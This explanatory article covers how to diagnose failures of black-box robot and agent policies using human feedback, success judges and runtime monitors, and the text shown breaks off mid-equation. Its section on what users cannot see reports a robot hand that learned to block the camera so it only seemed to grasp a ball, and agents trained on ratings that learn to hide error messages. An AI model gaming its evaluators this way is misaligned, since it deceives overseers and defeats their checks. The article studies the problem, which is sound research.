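# Human feedback for diagnosing why a black-box policy fails

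## What does it mean to diagnose a policy that cannot be looked into?

A policy is a learned rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. Robots, game-playing programs, and language-model agents that browse the web or write code all run on policies. Users often had no part in training the policy they use. When it fails, they can watch what it did but have no direct way to find out why. Diagnosing the failure means inferring its cause from the policy's behaviour, with the help of whatever the user can say or show about the task.

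*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who buys a factory-trained robot and tells it "get my mug". The robot crashes. It was trained on ceramic and metal mugs, and this mug is glass, but the user does not know what the training covered. If the robot has run into the coffee table, the user could just as reasonably blame the table, or the spot where the mug stood, as the glass. Andi Peng, the paper's first author, says in MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot* that when robots fail today, "we don't really know why".

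Repairing a policy is hard when nobody knows why it fails. Retraining it by trial and error (reinforcement learning) takes a lot of resources and requires someone who can define a score for good behaviour. Recording the task repeatedly under varied conditions takes a lot of the user's time. Data augmentation takes less effort because the user records the task once, and software makes edited copies in which a mug, for example, is steel or red, while the actions stay the same. But training on these copies helps only if the edited property doesn't matter to the task, so someone has to find out which properties don't matter.

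### What black-box access permits

A policy $\pi$ maps each state $s$ of the scene to an action $a$, or to a set of probabilities over actions. A rollout is one complete run from a starting situation, recorded as $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. The training reward $R$ gives a number to each action in each state, and reinforcement learning adjusts $\pi$ to make the total over a rollout, $\sum_h \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$, high on average, where $\gamma$ discounts later steps. (A policy trained to imitate recordings may have had no explicit $R$; the recordings take its place.) The true reward $R'$ is what the user wants from the task. Because it is in the user's head, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) treats it as unobservable.

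*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines levels of access to an AI system, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adopts its definitions. Black-box access lets one design inputs, run the system on them and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inner workings, such as some neuron activations or the probabilities from which the system draws its output. White-box access is full access, including to weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to train the system further.

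A policy's outputs are actions, so a black-box user can run experiments as well as watch. For example, they can put a glass mug in front of the robot, then a ceramic one in the same place, and compare what happens. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, collected 64,000 pairs of states and actions from a frozen walking policy in simulation and fitted a second, readable model to them without touching the policy's weights.

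Black-box access rules out any explanation based on the policy's internal quantities. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives an example of such an explanation. OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements, failed an attempt at a task with a black bowl. An internal feature for closing the gripper now supplied 30% of the evidence for the monitor's alarm, while no feature for having grasped the bowl ever became active. Someone with only a video of the arm could not measure either kind of feature.

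Researchers define "black box" differently. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) counts OpenVLA's action probabilities as black-box output, though the 2024 definitions classify sampling probabilities as grey-box. Peng and colleagues use "black box" to mean that their system does not know which colours, shapes and so on appeared in the policy's training. Their diagnosis treats the policy as closed, but their last step trains it further on new data, which requires more than black-box access under any definition.

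This kind of diagnosis requires control over the policy's inputs and a policy that stays the same from one run to the next. For a robot, choosing the inputs means rearranging a real room or having software that can edit the scene, and Peng and colleagues assume that such software is available. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that the provider of a hosted model can update it silently, after which an investigator can no longer reproduce the failure. They also imagine a financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can check whether poisoned training data explains the change, but an outside regulator has only the assistant's outputs to reason from, so the regulator's conclusion deserves less confidence.

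### The scene has changed, or the wish has

A policy can fail because of a state shift or a reward shift. In a state shift, the starting scene differs from the training scenes. For example, an object may have a new colour or material, or something new, such as a cat, may be in the room. In a reward shift, the user's reward $R'$ differs from the training reward $R$. Peng and colleagues give the example of a robot that was trained to get apples when told "get the fruit", but whose user wants any fruit. Neither the user nor the system has information beforehand about which shift has happened, and both can happen in a single run.

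Two different causes of failure can produce identical behavior. A robot that leaves an orange on the table may never have encountered an orange in training, or it may have learned that oranges earn no reward. In either case, it will pick up an apple put in the orange's place. It is often just as hard to tell from a recording whether a policy pursued the wrong goal or pursued the right one badly.

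Nor do scenes and wishes exhaust the possibilities. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five parts of the interaction that can change between training and use:

- the starting state,
- the way a state turns into an observation (a faulty camera, for instance),
- the implementation of the policy (someone compresses the network to run on cheaper hardware),
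- the way the world responds to an action,
- the reward.

They write that working out from observed data which of these has changed is still an open problem. They also construct a case in which two changes hide each other. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the side correctly. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but somebody has mirrored the camera. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so the observations alone may not reveal either change until the agent moves and its movements appear mirrored.

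Even if the system correctly finds that the glass material caused the robot's failure, it still does not know whether the robot should learn to ignore that material. A concept is a property of the scene that a person can name, such as an object's colour, shape or presence. It is task-relevant if the user wants behaviour to depend on it and task-irrelevant if not. For a user who wants all mugs handled the same way, glass is task-irrelevant, and the robot should learn to ignore it. Another user regards the glass object as a cup and did not mean "get my mug" to include it. For that user the material is task-relevant, and a robot that learned to ignore it would bring the wrong object.

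No amount of data about the policy can separate these two users. The probability of a rollout is

$$p(\tau) = d(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

that is, the chance $d$ of the starting scene, multiplied at every step by the policy's probability of the action and the world's probability $P$ of the next state. The true reward $R'$ appears nowhere in it. Put the same policy in two identical kitchens and the rollouts will have the same distribution, however many anyone records and however cleverly anyone edits the scenes. Experiments on the policy can establish whether its behaviour varies with the glass. Whether it *should* vary is a fact about the person, and the evidence for it has to come from the person.

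That evidence can be indirect and ambiguous. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer a user's intent from demonstrations, and its examples show this ambiguity. A user who puts a paintbrush in a bag could be packing art supplies, in which case modelling clay belongs in the bag too, or setting aside painting supplies, in which case clay and a sketchbook are irrelevant.

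### What the user can contribute

Four forms of feedback matter most here. A success label is the user's yes-or-no judgment of whether a rollout, or an outcome in it, was what they wanted. A comparison records which of two rollouts the user prefers. A demonstration is a recording of the user doing the task as they want it done. In a correction, the user stops a running policy and replaces the bad action with a better one.

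Types of feedback differ in how much effort they require and how much information they convey. To give labels or comparisons, the user only has to watch the policy, which, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, does not require being able to do the task. Behaviour that the user produces usually conveys more information. Each comparison conveys little, and the survey warns that reward models built on comparisons are prone to credit the wrong feature of the behaviour, which is a weakness when the aim is to find the cause of a failure.

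Demonstrations and corrections are easy to confuse because the user acts in both. Metz and colleagues formally define a correction relative to the stretch of behaviour it improves, while a demonstration needs no such reference. When a robot drops an object on the way, a correction shows how to pick it up again, but the more useful lesson is how to carry it without dropping it. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore have the operator finish the correction, reset the scene and demonstrate the whole task from the same start, which they call a "counterfactual demonstration". Peng and colleagues had already used that term in a different sense, which is the one relevant to diagnosis. Their counterfactual demonstration is a rollout of the policy itself in an edited scene where it acts as the user wanted, shown to the user so that they can learn which change mattered.

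### Three decisions, and several things called a cause

A system that tries to learn about a failure from its user must decide whether the run failed by that user's standard, what to ask for next, and what caused the failure. In the mug example, Peng and colleagues' system asks for a success label, requests one demonstration if the answer is no, and then searches for the smallest change to the scene under which the policy's actions match the demonstration. The decisions depend on one another. A mistaken "no" makes the system search for the cause of a failure that never happened, and asking for a demonstration wastes effort if a label would have been enough.

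Researchers use the word "cause" for at least four things. For Peng and colleagues, a cause is a concept. For example, the robot fails to fetch a mug because it is glass, and would have fetched it if it were ceramic.

Ziegler and colleagues look for the cause of failure in the policy's inputs. They control a simulated four-legged robot whose scene may contain nothing unusual. A constant error of 0.3 radians per second in the gyroscope that measures turning stopped the robot from walking in all 16 runs. With an offset in a joint sensor on one hind leg, it walked in 3 of 16. Editing the furniture in the scene would not have revealed either fault. When they replaced the joint sensor's reading with its normal value for the same point in the stride, the robot walked in all 16 fresh runs.

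A cause of failure can also be a kind of situation. One policy that Ankile and colleagues studied succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures fell within a quarter of the possible starting states. Knowing that region is enough to decide where an operator should spend the next hour, but it does not explain what is difficult about the region, which may have no everyday name.

Work on language-model agents usually identifies the cause of a failure as a step in the run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it turns the failed run into a success, and they take the earliest decisive error as the cause. Which errors are decisive depends on what happens after the correction. For example, an agent might read the wrong fare at step 3 and then, independently, add up the total wrongly at step 9. Zhang and colleagues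 assume that the later actions are corrected too, which makes step 3 the cause. Under the definition in *ReCast* (2026), the system itself re-runs from the corrected step. If it makes the same addition error again, correcting step 3 does not make the run succeed. Correcting step 9 doesn't either, because the fare is still wrong, so the run has no decisive error. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) drops the requirement that a single correction must make the run succeed, and by its definition both steps contributed to the failure.

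Most of these are claims about what would have happened otherwise, which a recording of what did happen cannot establish. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who reads the transcript of a finished run cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They say the researcher should save the state of the run partway through, restore it, change only the history shown to the agent (by repairing an earlier error, for example), and let the same agent continue. Black-box access allows this test, provided the restored state really is the old one. In their own trial, with a fixed policy and tools that failed at random, the restored states matched the originals exactly by the usual check. The continuations still differed from the live run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of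 the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time, because the saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator. Once they saved that as well, all 24 agreed.

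## How can a system tell that a rollout failed by the user's standard?

The system can simply ask the user whether the rollout failed. A yes or no takes a few seconds and is the closest the system can come to measuring the true reward. If the user has just watched the robot crash into the coffee table, they can report the failure themselves, so the system doesn't need a model to classify the video.

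Asking a person to judge every rollout takes a lot of work when there are many. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that a single robot-learning experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of rollouts. RoboArena, a comparison of seven robot policies, used human evaluators at seven institutions for 600 episodes. Researchers more often run only 20 to 30 real trials per policy, which is too few to distinguish policies with statistical confidence. Diagnosis adds to the work because every edited scene or replaced sensor reading produces another rollout that someone has to classify.

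Some of those runs happen with no person present. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) improved a robot arm's policy on five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard. People labelled the real runs when they reset the scene, which they had to do anyway. But the method also used 500 imagined runs per task, generated by a video model, and the researchers relied on an automated success judge for those.

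### From frames to a verdict

Most success judges in 2026 are vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The judge receives the instruction and some frames from the recording, and returns a verdict on whether the rollout succeeded. It doesn't need access to the policy's internals, so the same judge can in principle evaluate any robot.

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes one such judge in detail. It takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other camera. The prompt defines success as completing the instruction by the end of the attempt, so a dropped object or a wrong placement counts as failure. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a score for every word-piece it could produce next. RoboJev uses only two of these scores, $z_1$ for "true" and $z_0$ for "false", and turns them into a probability of success:

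$$p = \frac{e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0+b_0)/T}+e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}$$

The $b$ terms are small corrections. Chen chose the temperature $T$ on separate labelled runs so that $p$ would match the real success rate. For example, about 80% of the runs that get 0.8 should be successes. A run with $p$ above 0.5 counts as a success. Judging one run takes about a quarter of a second on a data-centre GPU, and judging a thousand costs roughly 19 cents in computing time.

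Other judges differ mainly in how they extract the answer. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities of affirmative and negative answers in ready-made models, with no extra training. *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) sends 32 frames to GPT-5 and asks for a 0 or 1, a progress score from 0 to 100, and a one-sentence reason.

### How often the verdict is right

Until recently it was hard to tell how well a judge detects failures, because researchers usually tested it on data from a single collection effort, with one robot, one camera arrangement and one definition of failure. Many of the failures were also artificial. Researchers often create them by pairing a video of a success with a different instruction, and a judge can do well on such data by picking up traces of how the data was made.

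For FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots, and kept the original collectors' outcome labels. Three quarters of the failures were unintentional. The team inspected about a quarter of the collection by hand and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

They then ran 13 judges on FailBench: six general-purpose vision-language models, two general robotics models, and five models built to detect robot failures. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge correctly identifies. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. Ordinary accuracy can hide this behaviour when most runs have the same outcome. The specialist RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the runs were failures. On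 FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma-4-31B came second with 0.75. Gemini's score varied widely by source, with 0.90 on one and 0.60 on another. The hardest source showed people steering a robot arm through assembly work on a standard task board, where success depends on whether parts made contact. The 13 judges averaged 0.52 on that source, barely better than coin-flipping, and none scored above 0.60.

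Navasardyan and colleagues think that the visual evidence matters more than the type of robot or task. In the errors they read, judges usually noticed when the robot had picked up the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, but tended to miss a slipping grasp, jaws that closed on nothing, or a part released slightly out of place. They present this as an impression, since they read only a small share of the errors. It fits the assembly scores and is plausible, because whether a peg sits fully in its hole may come down to a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole table.

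A further experiment tested whether enlarging such small evidence would help the judge. A model looked at four frames and the instruction, then drew a box around the region most likely to show whether the rollout had succeeded. The judge then saw only that region from the fixed cameras. Gemini's average rose by 2.3 points, as cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Combining the three best judges by majority vote gained about as much, at three times the cost. Neither change came close to solving the problem of judging contact-rich assembly.

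More surprisingly, extra training on failures made the five specialist judges worse at recognising failures elsewhere. All five scored below the general-purpose models they were built from, although two of the differences were tiny. RoboReward-8B, for example, scored 0.62 and its base model 0.675. Guardian almost tied with its base model, but only because FailBench includes two sources from Guardian's developers; without those, Guardian scored 0.596 and its base model 0.639.

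RoboReward-8B looks much better in the paper that introduced it, *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), where it ranked first of 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes. The two tests measure different things, however. Lee and colleagues measured the average error of a progress score from 1 to 5, and much of their data consists of successful demonstrations that they turned into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. Errors also varied widely between data sources in their test, with GPT-5 off by an average of 0.28 levels on one and 1.37 on another.

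### Newer models and higher scores

FailBench's best score could be out of date, because it came from Gemini 3 Flash, a 2025 model. In October 2026, Chen published results for newer models on two test sets. One contained runs from the SO-101, a low-cost arm that RoboJev had also seen in training. The other came from labs and robot set-ups that were not in RoboJev's robot-specific training.

| Judge | Frames from main camera | SO-101 arm, balanced accuracy | Other labs and robots, balanced accuracy |
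|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's starting model | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

RoboJev's training helped on the familiar arm but had no measurable effect elsewhere, which agrees with FailBench. The general-purpose models had no such training on the SO-101, yet their scores fell just as steeply between the two columns, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. The second set of videos is probably harder to judge in general.

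The two papers give mixed evidence on whether judges have improved. Both draw on the same collection of SO-101 runs, where the best score in FailBench was 0.78 and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% in Chen's test, which suggests a large improvement. They also share the source behind the right-hand column, but Gemini 3 Flash had already reached 0.83 on it in FailBench. The two teams used different selections of videos from both sources. The safest reading is that the newest models are very good on some set-ups and still wrong about a fifth to a quarter of the time on others.

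TOPReward reports a still higher headline figure, a ROC-AUC of 0.965 on 279 episodes (150 successes and 129 failures). This doesn't contradict FailBench's 0.77, partly because the two figures use different measures. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It measures how well a judge ranks runs, without requiring a threshold between failure and success. A system that must act on a single run needs a threshold, and that threshold can be set in the wrong place. On the other labs and robots, RoboJev had a ROC-AUC of 0.890, but its balanced accuracy, which depends on the threshold, was 78.2% on the same runs.

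The second reason is that all 279 episodes came from one robot platform in one benchmark. Both papers measured the ROC-AUC of a third judge, Robometer-4B, so its results show the effect of the source. Chen and colleagues found a ROC-AUC of 0.930 on their episodes, but it got 0.777 on Chen's SO-101 runs, which involve the same family of arms. A user can learn little from a single published number about how good a judge will be in their own kitchen, and would learn more from a few dozen labelled runs recorded there.

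### Which way a judge errs

If the system misjudges a rollout, it will either search for the cause of a failure that didn't happen or leave a real failure undiagnosed.

Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B and found a bias towards judging runs successful. In the errors they examined, the model often identified the doubtful point and then passed the run anyway. In one case its reasoning was "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stayed empty for the rest of the video, but the model's output described the apple as clearly visible inside. More deliberation didn't seem to fix this, since wrong answers came with longer reasoning than right ones (1,868 characters on average against 1,464). The researchers read these traces without a fixed protocol and looked at only one model, so the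 size of the bias is unknown.

Wu and Gao found the opposite. They tested their GPT-5 judge on 100 real-robot videos that people had labelled. It agreed with the human label on 78, recognising 45 of the 50 failures (specificity 0.90) but only 33 of the 50 successes (recall 0.66). They had instructed the judge to answer 1 only if the robot had fully completed the task as described, which may have contributed to the missed successes. Human evaluators had sometimes given credit for partial attempts that the judge scored as failures.

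This strictness is a bigger problem when the policy rarely fails. If the same error rates held for a policy that succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, the judge would catch 9 of the 10 failures but would also mark about 31 successes as failures. Fewer than a quarter of its 40 alarms would be real. For a policy that succeeds in only 20 of 100 runs, about nine in ten alarms would be real. When a robot nearly always works, a system would therefore do well to have the user confirm an alarm before looking for causes.

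A designer can deliberately shift the balance between missed failures and false alarms. When Guo and colleagues had their judge answer yes or no directly, it passed 8 of the 18 failures in a hand-labelled sample of 40 runs. They then counted a run as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of false successes. This suited their purpose of collecting good runs for training. But the direct answers had already missed 7 of the 22 real successes, and a stricter threshold cannot recover those. In diagnosis, the same threshold would produce more false alarms.

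A threshold that works for one robot may not suit another. RoboJev's probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points on average for the SO-101 and by about 15 for the other labs and robots, where they were often too low. Chen recommends choosing the threshold using labelled runs from the setting where the judge will be used.

Lee and colleagues measured how a judge's errors affect the policy trained on its rewards. They trained a robot arm by reinforcement learning on two tasks and changed only the source of the reward. With a person's yes-or-no labels, success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 75%, and success at opening a drawer from 10% to 90%. With RoboReward-8B as judge, the policies reached 50% and 80%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google DeepMind had trained on robot data, they reached 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the gap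 between the person and RoboReward could partly be luck, especially for the drawer. The gap between the person and Gemini on the monkey task is too large to be explained by luck. A policy can also learn to exploit a judge's errors when it trains on that judge's rewards.

### Watching the policy while it runs

A success judge evaluates what happened in the scene, while a runtime monitor checks the policy's own behaviour for signs of trouble, often early enough to stop the robot before it breaks something.

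Sentinel, which Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes, relies on the fact that many robot policies plan several steps ahead. At time $t$ the policy samples a sequence of $h$ actions. The robot carries out the first $k$ of them, and then the policy samples a new sequence. The old and new sequences overlap for $h-k$ steps:

$$(a_{t+k\mid t},\ldots,a_{t+h-1\mid t}) \quad\text{and}\quad (a_{t+k\mid t+k},\ldots,a_{t+h-1\mid t+k}),$$

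where $a_{i\mid t}$ is the action planned at time $t$ for step $i$. Sentinel compares the probability distributions of the two plans over this overlap. If the arm was about to pass a cup on the left and a moment later is about to pass it on the right, the distance between the distributions is large. A set of successful runs establishes how much disagreement is normal, and anything well beyond that raises an alarm.

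Checking whether a robot's plans are consistent misses some failures, because a stalled robot makes the same plan over and over. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. With both checks, it detected over 97% of the failures of one common type of policy, in simulation and on real robots. That figure doesn't account for false alarms on successful runs.

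Whether a black-box user can run such a monitor depends on what the monitor measures. Sentinel needs only observations and sampled actions, so a user can run it if they can call the policy repeatedly on the same observation and see the planned actions. A user who sees only the robot's movements gets one sample per situation and can't see the part of the plan the robot discarded. The overview by Navasardyan and colleagues also covers other monitors. FAIL-Detect works from a policy's inputs and outputs, so a black-box user can run it. SAFE predicts failure from the policy's hidden states, and GUARD removes stored intermediate results to see how much an action depends on them, so both require access to the policy's internals. FIPER combines the randomness of the sampled actions, which a black-box user could estimate, with a measure that uses the policy's internal representation of the scene.

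Access to a policy's internals doesn't guarantee better failure detection. Monitors based on hidden states are less accurate when the scene is cluttered, the lighting changes, objects are new or instructions are reworded, and these same changes tend to make a policy fail in someone's home.

These monitors detect hesitation, inconsistency or departure from earlier successful runs. Under a reward shift, a policy can smoothly fetch the wrong thing in a familiar scene and show none of these signs, so the monitors don't detect that it failed by the user's standard. Using successful runs to set the threshold doesn't help either, unless this particular user judged those runs successful.

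### What the instruction leaves out

Vision-language judges at least take the user's instruction into account. Chen and colleagues scored 150 successful videos with the right instruction and again with instructions from other tasks. The average log-probability of "True" fell from −1.68 to −5.04, or from a typical probability of about 19% to under 1%.

A judge can detect a reward shift when the instruction states what the user wants. If the robot that learned to fetch only apples when told "get the fruit" leaves an orange on the table and returns with nothing, the judge can see that it fetched no fruit. But the user might say "get the fruit" when they want an apple, and the robot might bring an orange. Even a judge that always assessed the literal task correctly would call this a success, because the robot brought fruit as requested, though the user would call it a failure.

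Better vision wouldn't fix that, because the verdict depends only on the instruction $u$ and the frames $V$, which are the same for satisfied and dissatisfied users. If a share $q$ of users would accept the run, any judge given only $u$ and $V$ is wrong for at least a share $\min(q, 1-q)$ of all users. This share could be large for the glass that some people call a mug and others call a cup.

A fuller instruction can cover the preferences that users know they have and think to mention. But users often discover a preference only when the robot violates it, and by then they are already giving feedback. The system could store that feedback and add it to later instructions so that users don't have to repeat it.

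Even tasks that sound unambiguous involve such choices. Guo and colleagues count a drawn circle as complete if its ends meet within a small tolerance, and count scooping snacks as a success if most of what the robot moved lands in the bowl. A user who has to clean up the spilled snacks might prefer a stricter rule.

The published accuracy figures mostly exclude such cases. For FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues left out runs that one source's operators had rated "suboptimal" and runs that another source had scored 4 out of 5. This makes sense for comparing judges on clear outcomes, but reasonable users are most likely to disagree about the runs in between, so the scores probably overstate how often a judge would agree with a particular user.

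### What the user cannot see

The user decides what counts as success, but can still be mistaken about what the robot did. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw the scene from one angle and rewarded the apparent grasp as much as a real one. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

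Lang, Foote and colleagues later gave the problem a mathematical form in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, a person who sees only an observation $o$ of a run $\tau$ rates it by its expected value given what they saw, $\mathbb{E}[G(\tau)\mid o]$, where $G$ is the run's true value to them. Training on such ratings favours policies that look good. A software agent might hide its error messages or waste effort making its good work visible. A system that accounts for what the person could see can sometimes recover the true values from their feedback. In other cases, different values fit the feedback equally well, however much of it there is.

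A policy under diagnosis stays fixed while the user labels its runs, so these labels don't teach it to look successful. It may have learned to do that earlier from someone else's feedback, and a camera angle can also mislead by accident. FailBench contains a case similar to the 2017 one, but with a model as the judge. A gripper failed to close on some grapes. From one camera the grapes appear to be between its jaws, while two other cameras show them still lying on the table. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and still answered that the attempt had succeeded, so extra cameras help only if the judge compares the views.

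People more readily notice when they can't tell whether a rollout failed. For Chen's evaluation, one person watched 200 videos, each from a different public robot dataset, and marked 65 as ambiguous. RoboJev judged 93.3% of the other 135 correctly. A system that accepted only yes or no would have forced the person to guess on nearly a third of the videos, and would then have treated those guesses as the user's standard. Allowing "can't tell" as a third answer would avoid this and prompt the system to show another angle or a longer recording. Sometimes no camera in the room can show what matters, such as whether a plug is fully in its socket, but a force sensor in the robot's wrist can settle it at once, and so can the user by touching the plug.

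## When should it ask for a success label, and when for a demonstration?

A user who has watched a run can label it in perhaps two seconds. A demonstration can easily take a minute, and someone has to reset the scene first. If the system requested a demonstration whenever a success judge reported a failure, users would spend much of their time correcting runs that had actually succeeded. Labels alone would show which runs failed, but the system could take a long time to learn from them what the user wanted instead.

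### When a verdict needs checking

As Wu and Gao's strict judge illustrated, alarms are less trustworthy when a policy rarely fails. That judge recognised 90% of failures but also marked 34% of successes as failures. If a share $f$ of a policy's runs fail, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a run with a "failed" verdict really failed:

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{"failed"}) = \frac{0.90\,f}{0.90\,f + 0.34\,(1-f)}$$

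If half of all runs succeed, the probability that a run judged "failed" really failed is 0.45/0.62, or about 73%. If 90% succeed, it is 0.09/0.396, or about 23%. A "failed" verdict multiplies the odds of failure by 0.90/0.34, or about 2.6, but odds that start at 1 to 9 rise only to about 1 to 3.4.

| Runs that succeed | "Failed" verdict is right | "Succeeded" verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 62% |
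| 50% | 73% | 87% |
| 90% | 23% | 98% |
| 99% | 3% | 99.8% |

The system should generally ask the user for a success label when answering takes less time than the user would lose, on average, if the system acted on a verdict that might be wrong. Suppose the system requested a one-minute demonstration after every "failed" verdict. If the policy succeeded in 90% of its runs, 77% of those requests would be unnecessary, wasting an average of 46 seconds per request. A label takes only two seconds, so asking for one first would save time. Even at a success rate of 50%, the average waste would be about 16 seconds. With this judge and these times, asking for a label first stops saving time only when the policy fails in more than about 92% of its runs.

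The system could also ignore the verdict. At a 90% success rate, it would then miss a real failure 23% of the time, so ignoring the verdict is better than asking for a label only if a missed failure wastes less than about nine seconds of the user's time.

The same arithmetic applies to runs that the judge passes. At a 90% success rate, fewer than 2% of passed runs are failures, so labeling each one is worthwhile only if the user would give up more than about two minutes to avoid missing a failure. The user probably wouldn't give up that much time over a badly wiped whiteboard, but might over a pan left on a hot stove. At a 50% success rate, 13% of passed runs are failures, and the threshold drops to about 15 seconds.

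All of this requires an estimate of $f$, which the system lacks when a user first switches the robot on. A few labels give only a rough estimate, since one failure in ten labelled runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It therefore makes sense to ask for labels often at first, and again after a change such as a move to a new kitchen, when the old estimate may no longer hold.

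### Which outcomes to show the user

During training, a robot can produce tens of thousands of outcomes, and nobody will label them all. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, developed a way to pick a few dozen, which they call reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ). It works as follows:

1. The user supplies photographs of the finished task. Singh and colleagues used 80 for each task on a real robot.
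2. The system trains a classifier to estimate, from a camera image $s$, the probability $p(y=1\mid s)$ that the task is complete.
3. The robot practises by reinforcement learning, with $\log p(y=1\mid s)$ as its reward.
4. At fixed intervals, the system takes the image with the highest $p(y=1\mid s)$ since its last question and asks the user whether it shows a success.
5. The system adds the answer to the classifier's training data and updates the classifier. The robot then continues to practise with the revised reward.

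The questions are needed because reinforcement learning tends to exploit a classifier's mistakes. A classifier is unreliable on images unlike its training data, and it will score some failures among them as successes. When the policy reaches one of these false positives by chance, it gets the same reward as it would for doing the task, so training reinforces the behavior that led there.

Asking for a success label on the image the classifier scores highest can be more useful than asking about the one it is least certain of, which is a common approach in active learning, where a system chooses its own training examples. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 to an image of a mug beside its coaster and 0.97 to an image in which the arm blocks the camera. The rewards are the natural logarithms of these probabilities, −0.69 and −0.03, so training pushes the policy towards blocking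 the camera. A label for the blocked-camera image would remove that incentive, which a label for the mug image would leave in place. If the highest-scoring image is instead a real success, the classifier gains a positive example, which is much scarcer than a negative one.

Singh and colleagues report that asking about the most uncertain images didn't work very well, but they give no figures. They do give success rates, each from ten trials, for three tasks on a real robot arm that had only camera images to go by. They compared RAQ with a classifier that asks no questions and with VICE, an earlier method that keeps retraining the classifier to tell the user's success photographs from the states the policy visits. They also tested RAQ combined with VICE.

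| Task | Questions | Robot time | Classifier, no questions | RAQ | VICE | VICE and RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Labels alone were not enough for the bookshelf task. RAQ's classifier learns from barely 0.1% of the data the robot collects, while VICE uses all of it. Singh and colleagues repeated the training five times in simulation. On the harder tasks, RAQ and VICE each succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so luck may explain some of the low figures in the table. Combining the two methods gave much more consistent results.

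In the combined method, a "no" from the user changes nothing because VICE already treats every visited state as a negative example. Questions therefore help only by adding confirmed successes to the data. Removing false positives can explain why questions help when RAQ is used on its own.

A system that diagnoses a finished policy shouldn't simply copy RAQ's choice of question, because a frozen policy doesn't learn to seek out the judge's false positives. If the policy usually succeeds and the judge is strict, most of the judge's errors will be successes marked as failures, so labels are most useful on "failed" verdicts. RAQ's choice becomes appropriate during repair, if the policy trains on the judge's rewards. RAQ also doesn't include a test of whether a question is worth asking at a given moment. Singh and colleagues set the interval between questions according to the expected length of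 training and the number of questions they were willing to ask.

### How much each kind of answer reveals

To choose between a label and a demonstration, the system needs a common measure of what it can learn from them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide one by treating every kind of feedback as a choice. In a comparison, the person chooses between two runs. In a demonstration, they choose one run out of all those they could have performed. The model assumes that people usually choose what they want but sometimes make mistakes:

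$$p(c\mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

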